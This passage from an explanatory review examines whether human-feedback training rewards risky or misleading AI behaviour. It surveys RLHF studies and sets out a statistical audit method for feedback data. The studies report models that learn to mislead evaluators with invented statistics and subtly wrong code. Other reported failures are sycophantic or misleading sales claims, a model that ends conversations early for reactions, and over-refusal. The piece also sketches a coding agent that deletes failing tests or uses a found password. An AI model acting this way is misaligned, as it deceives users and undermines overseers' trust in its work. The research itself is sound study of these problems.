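The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would score 0 too, so the researchers also checked the sign of the correlation. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355). According to Liang and colleagues, the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. This reading assumes that multiple-choice probabilities measure something like a belief, which is debatable.

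Training also made misleading but literally true statements more common, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. In the shopping test, such statements were associated with a customer outcome 0.49 points lower before training and 0.89 points lower afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. These are correlations based on a language model's labels. The model agreed with the majority of human judges 70 to 90% of the time, but the judges agreed only slightly with one another.

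The effects were much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. Misleading true statements increased by 57.8% in those scenarios but by only 7.9% in a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant. Still, Liang and colleagues found in the hindsight study that advisers trained only on shopping conversations did worse than the original model on general tests of truthfulness, while those trained on hindsight ratings did better. These results also come from an earlier generation of models, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with at most eight billion parameters.

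### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

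Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two separate runs, one using a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed two simple tests. In all three runs, people approved of the model's output more often after training, although the output was hardly more accurate.

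| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators had two answers to choose from, so the 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training, so they weren't taking less care.

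Before training, the model already invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical. After training, it invented plausible statistics and argued more consistently for one answer. Its wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students look for. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program from the model before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

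Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. Training cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on whether its argument sounded good. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

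They then repeated the version with Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so training on ordinary human preferences made the model better at the task. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, it learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model.

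The lead researcher of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the passage from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help, and the original paper didn't mention that the passage was withheld. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the other reading run or the programming run. They also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll was a lead researcher on the experiments with simulated users.

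The reading results therefore support a narrower claim than the original title suggests. Training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. This could happen with a question about somebody's motives or an obscure medical condition, but it is less likely when both the assistant and the reward model have the relevant document.

### A signal from real users at Meta

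Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on reactions from people using Meta's assistant and then tested it on live users. They used the Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a reply, which only about one message in 1,000 received. They chose it over thumbs ratings because it was more strongly associated with people still using the assistant in their second week, although this association doesn't show that the replies helped them.

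Researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

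| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The gain is statistically clear, but the lack of a heart on the other 99,872 messages does not show whether users were pleased with them.

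The trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and ended conversations too soon. People often add a heart when they say goodbye, so a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive a heart. The version with the largest weight learned this pattern and sometimes said goodbye in every reply to a confused user.

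The reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users rarely add a heart to a refusal. This is a greater concern than saying goodbye too often, which is mostly a nuisance. Han and colleagues tried to filter these refusals out of the training data, but it helped little, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter the penalties. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

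Safety scores fell in both versions that used the hearts. The researchers show the size of the fall only in a chart and say it was similar for the two weights. The scores come from reward models, and the live test measured reactions rather than harm, so we can't tell whether more users received dangerous advice. One published example points the other way. When a user was having a bad day, the reply that scored higher on predicted hearts added an offer of support resources.

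The way Meta combined the rewards may have weakened the protection. Meta used the safety reward to score answers to deliberately harmful prompts and predicted hearts to score answers to prompts from ordinary use, so a cheerful but dangerous answer in an ordinary conversation about a relationship would get no safety score. Scoring every answer for both would let the penalty for harm offset the gain in approval. Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer is also helpful enough.

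Reducing the weight also helped. The smaller weight produced about a third of the larger weight's gain in hearts and a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes.

Meta's experiment is stronger evidence about cause than the GPT-4o update because Meta changed only one reward. Adding a reward based on real users' approval lowered the safety score. However, the base model is now old, and a heart is not quite the same signal as a thumbs-up, which users may give for a dry answer that solved their problem.

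### Human feedback that reduces harm

Meta's safety reward also came from human feedback. Expert annotators compared answers and marked safety violations, and the resulting reward model penalised unsafe answers. Human feedback therefore encouraged both riskier and safer behaviour in the same assistant, depending on who gave it and what they were judging.

Developers have long relied on the difference between helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models on separate comparisons for each, which became the HH-RLHF dataset. Training on both pushes the reward model towards a compromise between refusing every request, which is harmless but useless, and fulfilling every request, which helps people who shouldn't get help. In jailbreak tests by Siththaranjan and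 his co-authors on the same data, adding the harmlessness judgments reduced a reward model's preference for harmful answers but didn't remove it.

Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and assistants about once a week with fresh human feedback. These updates can correct a model that has learned a trick, if raters recognise the trick. If they don't, as with the simulated customers whose bookings had failed, each update rewards it again.

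In the same experiments, the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times as much divergence. Reward rises fastest per unit of divergence at the start, which gives developers a reason to stop early if they aren't sure the reward is right.

These models date from 2022, but the problem of balancing refusal and helpfulness remains. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that safety training still makes models refuse harmless requests that merely look suspicious. They trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, it earned a reward for being helpful, so refusing everything was a poor strategy. On harmful prompts, the reward had two parts:

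reward = harmfulness of the reasoning (capped at 0.3) + safety of the final answer

Rewarding harmful reasoning is meant to make the model work out what a dangerous reading of the request would involve before deciding whether to answer, instead of refusing at the first alarming word. The model would then help someone who asks how to kill a process on their computer, but not someone who asks how to blackmail a person.

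At first, the researchers applied the combined reward to the whole response. The reasoning became far more harmful than necessary, and the problem spread to harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful. They solved this by rewarding the reasoning and the final answer separately. Kim and Kumar report that the resulting model balanced safety against needless refusal better than any other open model of its type and size, and performed about as well as an earlier model with seven billion parameters.

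This method would be dangerous in a product that shows users the model's reasoning. In the published blackmail example, the model works through the first steps of the crime before refusing.

Automated systems, rather than human raters, judged SEAR's answers during training. A moderation tool scored harm, and a general reward model and a language-model judge scored helpfulness. The experiment shows that a developer can reduce both kinds of error without asking users what they like, although the automated judges may have their own biases.

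### The same behaviour without human approval

Automated rewards can make a model riskier as well as safer. Although Wen and colleagues present their programming experiment as a result about RLHF, no person rated the programs during training. The model received its reward whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and it learned to write wrong programs that looked right.

The researchers designed this reward to imitate human raters. In a pilot study, their evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The evaluators' verdicts correlated with the two-test reward at 0.59, almost as strongly as they correlated with each other (0.63), so the reward was a reasonable stand-in for human approval. But a developer who wrote too few tests, without ever consulting a rater, could have used the same reward, and the model would have learned the same thing.

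Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and these became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem in the other runs was that wrong answers could pass the check, whether a person or a program did the checking. Length limits may also explain some of the unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues point out that training limited programs to 384 tokens and cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which could have encouraged short, dense code.

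Wen and colleagues mention two older cases that involve no imitation of raters: a boat in a video game that circled and repeatedly hit the same target because this earned points, and a summarising model that wrote barely readable text because such text scored well on an automatic measure.

Instructions can also produce misleading answers without further training. When Liang and colleagues told existing assistants to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, GPT-4o-mini made 26.1% more unsupported claims. If a shop's assistant exaggerates, the shop's instructions may explain this better than the ratings used to train the assistant.

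Explanations other than human approval matter most for agents, which can learn to exceed their permissions even if no human has ever approved of it. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward when all the tests pass. It could fix the program, but it could also delete the failing test or use a password it found in another folder. If the reward depends only on the final result, all three strategies score the same when they succeed, and training will favour whichever succeeds most often.

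An agent breaking into another system or ignoring a limit is therefore not, by itself, evidence that human feedback rewards risk. To attribute the behaviour to preference feedback, a developer would need to show that it became more common when preference rewards had more weight and task rewards stayed the same, as Meta did for its friendly goodbyes. The reverse test would keep preference rewards fixed and change how strictly the task reward checks the agent's methods.

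Human approval could still matter in such a case by failing to correct the behaviour. If a task reward had taught an agent to take dangerous shortcuts, approvals like those in Anthropic's permission study would do little to discourage them, even if more were collected.

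## How to test feedback data for a bias towards risk

A developer doesn't have to train and release an assistant to find out whether its feedback favours risk. An auditor can look for the bias in the raters' choices, then in the reward model's scores, and then in the answers those scores select. A full audit has eight steps:

1. Define the risk in writing.
2. Label the responses without looking at the votes.
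3. Collect mixed pairs, in which only one response is risky.
4. Estimate how strongly raters favour the risky response.
5. Check whether length, format or correctness explains the preference.
6. Have the reward model score risky and safe answers to the same prompts.
7. Select answers with best-of-N and count the risky ones as N rises.
8. Find out later what happened to the people who received the answers.

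The later steps are worth doing even if the votes look neutral, because a reward model can favour something that its raters didn't.

### Defining and labelling the risk

The definition of risk should specify the harm, who would suffer it and how bad it would be, because each labeller will interpret a vague term like "harmful content" differently. For medical questions, recommending more than the maximum dose might count as severe, and leaving out a common side effect as mild. The definition should also state what doesn't count. If labellers treat a blunt tone as risky, the audit will partly measure whether raters like bluntness.

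Labellers then compare the two responses in each pair. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring the traits that feedback encourages, notes that comparing two responses for a trait is often easier than scoring each one separately. Its annotators can answer A, B, both or neither. An audit of risk needs all four options, because one of two harmless answers will nearly always be slightly less cautious, and a labeller forced to choose would mark it as risky. Only the pairs marked A or B are mixed pairs.

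The people who label which response is riskier shouldn't see which one the raters chose. Suppose raters have no preference for risk, but 10% of the pairs are hard to label, and the labellers assume that the winner in each of those is the riskier response. The riskier response will then appear to win 55% of the time (half of the 90% that are clear, plus all of the other 10%), and the auditor will report a bias that doesn't exist.

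Honest mistakes have the opposite effect. If labellers pick the wrong response as the risky one in 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 60% looks like 58%:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

A labelling error rate of e shrinks the distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e. An auditor can estimate e by having specialists relabel a few hundred pairs, then divide the observed distance by 1 − 2e. Here, dividing the observed 8 points by 0.8 gives the true 10. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated to which response won. Often they are related, because a labeller who reads an answer as quickly as the rater did is likely to miss the same flaws. Labellers therefore need something the raters lacked, such as security tests for code or a reference work on drug interactions.

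### Collecting mixed pairs

Existing datasets may contain few mixed pairs. If 2% of pairs are mixed, an auditor has to label 100,000 pairs to find 2,000 mixed ones. Generating new answers and collecting new votes is usually cheaper. Movva and colleagues note that their method of finding how paired answers differ doesn't use the votes, so a developer can check whether the pairs differ as intended before paying anyone to judge them.

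The answers should come from the base policy, because the theory defines the tilt as an average over that policy's answers. The raters should be the same kind of people who provide the real feedback, and they should follow the same instructions. The order of the two answers should be random, in case people tend to pick the first.

If every safe answer in the audit is a refusal, the results can't show whether raters prefer risk or just dislike refusals. Some pairs should include a safe answer that is as helpful as the risky one. For a question about losing weight quickly, the risky answer might be a crash diet and the safe one a detailed, realistic plan.

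### A worked example

Say an auditor has 2,000 mixed pairs with one vote each, and raters chose the risky response in 1,120 of them, or 56%. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 2,000) = 2.2 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 53.8% to 58.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The risky response leads by ln(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24, in log-odds. If this lead were the same in every pair, a pressure of 5 would, in the idealised theory, raise the share of risky responses from 10% to 27%.

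But the risky responses also tend to be longer, and raters often like long answers. The auditor therefore looks separately at the 900 pairs in which the two responses have about the same length:

| Pairs | Risky response chosen | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 1,120 | 56% | 53.8% to 58.2% |
| 900 of similar length | 459 | 51% | 47.7% to 54.3% |
| The other 1,100 | 661 | 60% | 57.2% to 63.0% |

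Response length may explain the result, since the win rate is 9 points lower in pairs whose responses are similar in length, with a margin of error of about 4 points on that difference. However, this doesn't show that raters are neutral about risk, because the 900 pairs are also consistent with a true win rate of 54%.

Pairs of answers with similar lengths may also differ from the other pairs in ways besides length. They might mostly be medical questions with two full answers, while the others might mostly contain a short refusal and a long, compliant answer. In that case, the auditor has compared two kinds of question and learned little about length. It would be better to compare pairs of the same kind, or to lengthen the safe answers without changing the advice and collect new votes.

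Even if length fully explains the preference for risky responses, a reward model trained on these votes could still favour those responses because they are longer. But the problem would be easier to fix, since the developer could correct for length without involving the raters.

Format needs the same check. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the training data of several public reward models, when only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. If risky answers contain more step-by-step lists, this preference alone could tilt the data towards them.

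Correctness is harder to control for. Raters may have chosen the risky answer because it was right and the safe one was wrong, and an auditor can rule this out by comparing only equally accurate answers. But when the danger lies in skilled help, accuracy is what makes an answer harmful, so this restriction would remove the pairs the audit is meant to examine. The auditor should therefore report the results with and without it.

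The margin of error above also assumes that the 2,000 votes are independent, which is unlikely if some people vote many times. With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same rater, the margin grows from 2.2 to 3.0 points. The confidence interval still excludes 50%, but it might not if the result were closer to 50%.

### How many pairs are enough

Small biases take a lot of data to find. For an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of pairs is:

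pairs needed = 1.96 / (win rate − 0.5)²

(The 1.96 here is a coincidence. It is the square of 1.4, which comes from adding the margins for the significance level and the 80% chance.)

Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 pairs, while distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 4,900. If labellers make mistakes in 10% of pairs, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.6%, and the number of pairs needed rises to about 7,700. The 900 pairs in the worked example would reliably reveal a bias only if the true win rate were around 54.7% or more.

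Even a win rate of 52% for risky responses, or 0.08 in log-odds, would double their share from 10% to 20% at a pressure of 10, if nothing else in training opposed it. An audit of a few hundred pairs could easily miss a bias this small, so a finding of "no significant bias" is not very reassuring.

### Severe cases can disappear in the average

Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 risky responses are severe, for example because they recommend a fatal dose. If raters rejected all 40, the risky response won 57.1% of the remaining pairs. If they chose all 40, it won 55.1% of the rest. The overall figure is 56% either way, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how raters treat severe responses, which matter most.

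The auditor should report severe cases separately, and will probably need to collect more of them. If raters rejected the risky answer in all 40 severe cases, the true rate at which they choose such answers could still be as high as about 7%. With 400 rejections out of 400, that upper limit would be below 1%.

Strong rejections of the risky response in a few pairs can also cancel out the tilt, as in the theory section. If raters choose the risky response 59% of the time in 95% of pairs, but 0.1% of the time in the other 5%, the pooled win rate is still 56% but the tilt is almost exactly zero.

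To detect a bias towards risk, an auditor needs more than one vote per pair of answers. Collecting ten votes on each of several hundred pairs would show where raters agree and where they are split. However, ten votes can't distinguish a 1% chance of winning from a 0.1% chance, so the estimate of the bias will be uncertain whenever some answers almost never win.

### Testing the reward model and the answers it selects

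To test the reward model, the auditor generates many risky and many safe answers to each prompt and compares the average scores of the two groups, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement with false beliefs. They subtracted each prompt's average score before comparing prompts, because reward scores have no natural zero. They also generated the answers with two different models so that the result wouldn't depend on one model's style.

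An auditor should also ask for the same tone and length in both sets, so that a preference about style isn't mistaken for one about risk. If the reward model has learned only what the raters expressed, the average gap between its scores for the two sets should roughly match how strongly the raters' votes favour one set. A much larger gap means the reward model has amplified the preference or learned it from other data.

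The best-of-N test then shows whether the gap affects behaviour. The auditor samples answers from a model that hasn't been told to be risky or safe, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest out of 1, 4, 16 and 64. Someone who doesn't know which setting produced each answer then counts the risky ones. Mild and severe cases need separate counts. It also helps to count refusals of harmless requests, because a reward model that always scores refusals highest would otherwise get a perfect result.

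This test also needs a large sample. Detecting a rise in risky answers from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 independent answers at each setting. Best-of-N seldom produces very rare answers, but longer training might lead the assistant to find them. The auditor should therefore also write some severely risky answers by hand and check how the reward model ranks them.

### Following up on outcomes

The last step is to ask people for a new rating once they know how things turned out, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiment. In a real product, the auditor would choose a random sample of conversations, record the first rating, wait long enough for the outcome to be known, and then ask the user for a second rating and for facts about what happened. "Did the hotel have your booking?" is a better question than "Are you still satisfied?", because a person can answer it without admitting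 to a mistake.

The main weakness of a follow-up survey is that users who came to harm may be less likely to reply. If 10% of users had a bad outcome, and 30% of them reply compared with 60% of everyone else, the rate of bad outcomes among respondents will be about 5%. Researchers can check some outcomes without asking users, for example by looking up whether a booking exists.

### Correcting thumbs ratings for who leaves them

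Thumbs ratings have a similar problem because most users never leave one. Suppose half of the users in 10,000 conversations are satisfied. If satisfied users rate 4% of the time and dissatisfied users 2%, the developer receives 200 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs. The positivity rate is 67%, although only 50% of users were satisfied.

If the developer knew how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, it could correct for the difference. Each thumbs-up stands for 25 satisfied users and each thumbs-down for 50 dissatisfied ones, which gives 5,000 users in each group. But the developer can't work out these rates from the thumbs data alone. With 97% of users silent, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

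To find the missing rates, the developer can pick conversations at random, ask those users whether they were satisfied, and look up which of them had already left a rating. Users can ignore this question too, but many more will answer it than leave a rating unprompted.

Comparing two kinds of conversation is somewhat easier. The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs is:

(satisfied users / dissatisfied users) × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

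If the second factor is the same for risky and ordinary conversations, it cancels out when the developer divides one ratio by the other. The comparison is then fair even though both positivity rates are too high.

However, a small difference in how often users leave ratings is enough to make this comparison misleading. If dissatisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time after ordinary answers but 1.4% of the time after risky ones, that difference alone can raise the positivity rate from 80% for ordinary answers to 85% for risky ones.

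### What each method can establish

Researchers have developed several tools that can replace or supplement parts of this procedure. They answer different questions:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting one attribute | Whether the attribute changes a score or a vote | How often real answers have the attribute |
| Extracting principles from votes | Which written rules reproduce the votes | Whether raters followed those rules |
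| Discovering features | Which differences predict the votes, including unexpected ones | Whether those differences caused the votes |
| Natural experiments in logs | How users react to something the assistant does only some of the time | How they react to things it always or never does |
| Delayed ratings | Whether approval survives the outcome | Harm that the user never notices |

Only the first of these methods lets the auditor change the answer and observe the effect. The others use data on what people and assistants did without the auditor's intervention.

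### Rewriting one attribute

A simple way to test whether a reward model rewards confidence, for example, is to compare its average scores for confident and unconfident answers. But the confident answers may also be better written. One could instead ask a language model to rewrite each answer to be less confident and compare the scores of the two versions, although language models tend to tidy up other things as well.

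Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. They take an answer that has the attribute, have a language model remove it, and then have the model put it back. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original:

effect = average of (score with the attribute restored − score with it removed)

If an answer started without the attribute, a language model rewrites it to add the attribute, then rewrites that version to remove it. Because the model wrote both versions, any general tidying should affect them equally and cancel out when the two are compared.

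The researchers tested the double rewrite on an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The first rewrite changed the opening but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the simpler estimates got worse, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

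They then applied the method to leading public reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may mostly come from how people have measured it. In the worked example above, then, a longer answer may win because of something that tends to come with length, such as more complete instructions, and that could be what makes it risky.

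Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60, but the method assumes that the language model makes the same kinds of unwanted change whether it is adding a feature or removing one. That is plausible for typos, but doubtful for risk. An assistant trained to be safe will add a warning to an answer when told to, but when told to remove one it may also soften the advice, so the errors don't cancel. Some risks also can't be changed while everything else stays fixed, because making instructions for a toxin less dangerous means making them less accurate or less complete.

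Adding and removing an attribute can also have effects of different sizes. A reward model might lower an answer's score a lot when a needed warning is removed, but raise it only slightly when a warning is added to an answer that didn't need one. Averaging the two effects would hide this difference, so an auditor should report them separately.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewriting but also asked people to judge the results, which shows where reward models differ from the human preferences they are meant to predict. They created 100 pairs for each of five features, including sycophancy and vagueness, and had three people vote on each pair. Reward models disagreed with the human majority especially often about vagueness and jargon, in more than half of the pairs.

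In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the flattering version about 50% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often, though not always in the same pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges, all from 2024 or 2025, chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human votes with these judges might have made an assistant more sycophantic. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The example given of a sycophantic rewrite adds gushing praise to a question about exercise, so the result may not apply to quiet agreement with a false belief.

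Their measure treats the human majority's judgement as correct. That is reasonable when testing for a bias towards vagueness, but not when testing for a bias towards risk. If people overlook a danger, a reward model that fails to penalise it will match their judgements perfectly.

Similar rewrites can help to repair a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained theirs on extra pairs in which the answer rewritten to include the unwanted feature loses, and its disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to do this without choosing the features in advance. A model proposes features that might explain the reward model's preferences. The developer keeps those that seem unrelated to quality, adds them to the losing answers and trains the reward model to prefer the better answers anyway. *BiasReducer* (2026) deals with unwanted changes differently,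 by comparing each rewrite with a matched control rewrite.

### Extracting principles from votes

An auditor who already has a large set of votes may want to know what rules would explain them. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards, starting with the judgments and looking for the principles:

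1. A language model reads each pair and its vote, and proposes principles that could explain the choice.
2. An algorithm groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often it picks the same winner as the rater.
5. They keep the principles that do best.

A language model trained to be helpful and harmless may be unwilling to propose or apply an unpleasant principle, such as "choose the more dangerous answer". Researchers tested something close to this by reversing all the votes in a dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed votes only 27% of the time when asked to pick the better answer, but 66% when it followed the extracted principles. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than guessing.

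To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 candidate principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 votes. One of these principles was to choose the answer that "presents a definitive stance without nuance". In Chatbot Arena, it applied to 11.4% of pairs and matched the vote in 57.1% of them. In PRISM, it applied to 31.2% of pairs and matched the vote in 49.1% of them, about the same as guessing. Arena voters therefore seem to have leaned towards answers without nuance, while PRISM raters did not.

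The extracted principles may not be the ones people used, because different lists can explain the same votes equally well, as the researchers acknowledge. With 400 candidate principles, about 20 would also pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance even if none had any effect, so an auditor should confirm a suspicious principle on new votes.

For risk, the most serious flaw is in the last step, which by default discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. Even a very strong preference for dangerous medical advice could be discarded because few pairs involve medicine. The search for biases described above left this step out, and an audit of risk should do the same or run the method only on mixed pairs.

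Feedback Forensics grew out of this work. It usually starts with a fixed list of traits instead of generating new ones. A language model marks which answer in each pair has more of a trait, and the toolkit compares these marks with the votes. The main result is a "strength", defined as agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait is relevant. The order of the answers is random, so this simplifies to:

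strength = (pairs the trait wins − pairs it loses) / all pairs

In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, the strength was 0.10 for confident statements, −0.05 for admitting limitations or uncertainty and −0.05 for refusing to answer. So for every 100 pairs, the more confident answer won about 10 more times than it lost. Being factually correct had a strength of 0.11, so voters also rewarded accuracy. The effects of confidence and accuracy are hard to separate, because correct answers may also sound more confident, and the language model that marked the answers may have marked some as correct because they sounded confident.

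Because the denominator is all pairs, a rare trait can never have a high strength. A trait that is relevant in 1% of pairs can't exceed 0.01, even if raters choose it every time. The −0.05 for refusals could mean that refusals were relevant in 10% of pairs and lost three-quarters of them, or that they were relevant in 5% and lost every time. An auditor should therefore look at the win rate and the relevance separately.

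The toolkit is more useful for comparing groups of raters. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same 10,000 pairs. Experts still preferred longer answers, but less strongly than the other two groups. The strength of this preference was about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. An auditor could run the same comparison for risk to see whether specialists are worth their cost.

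The same method can also compare two models. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena and released a different one to the public. The Arena version was far more verbose and enthusiastic (strengths above 0.9) but expressed only slightly less uncertainty (−0.03). The version that seemed made to please voters therefore differed from the public one mainly in style.

### Discovering features and using logs

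Both of these methods depend on a person or language model thinking of the right trait. Movva and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders to find how the answers differ, then naming the differences. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing. At least one of the features active in a pair matched the rater's explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore capture some of what the raters had in mind, but an auditor still has to read the examples behind each label and rewrite answers to test whether the feature changes votes.

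Natural experiments in logs suit a company that builds on someone else's model and can't change how it behaves. In Kireyev's study of refusals, labelling cost about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. He suggests using the same design to study other behaviours that vary by chance, such as hedging. Studying hedging would be a useful test of whether real users punish caution, because it would compare answers that all give the user some help but differ in how sure they sound.

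The comparison is fair only if chance decides which answer the user gets. Kireyev checked that nearly all the WildChat conversations used the same randomness settings, but visitors to the LMSYS site could change theirs, and the site didn't record their choices. The labels are also imperfect. The two language models used to detect refusals gave the same label to 89% of first replies, and their labels would probably match less often for hedging, which is harder to define.
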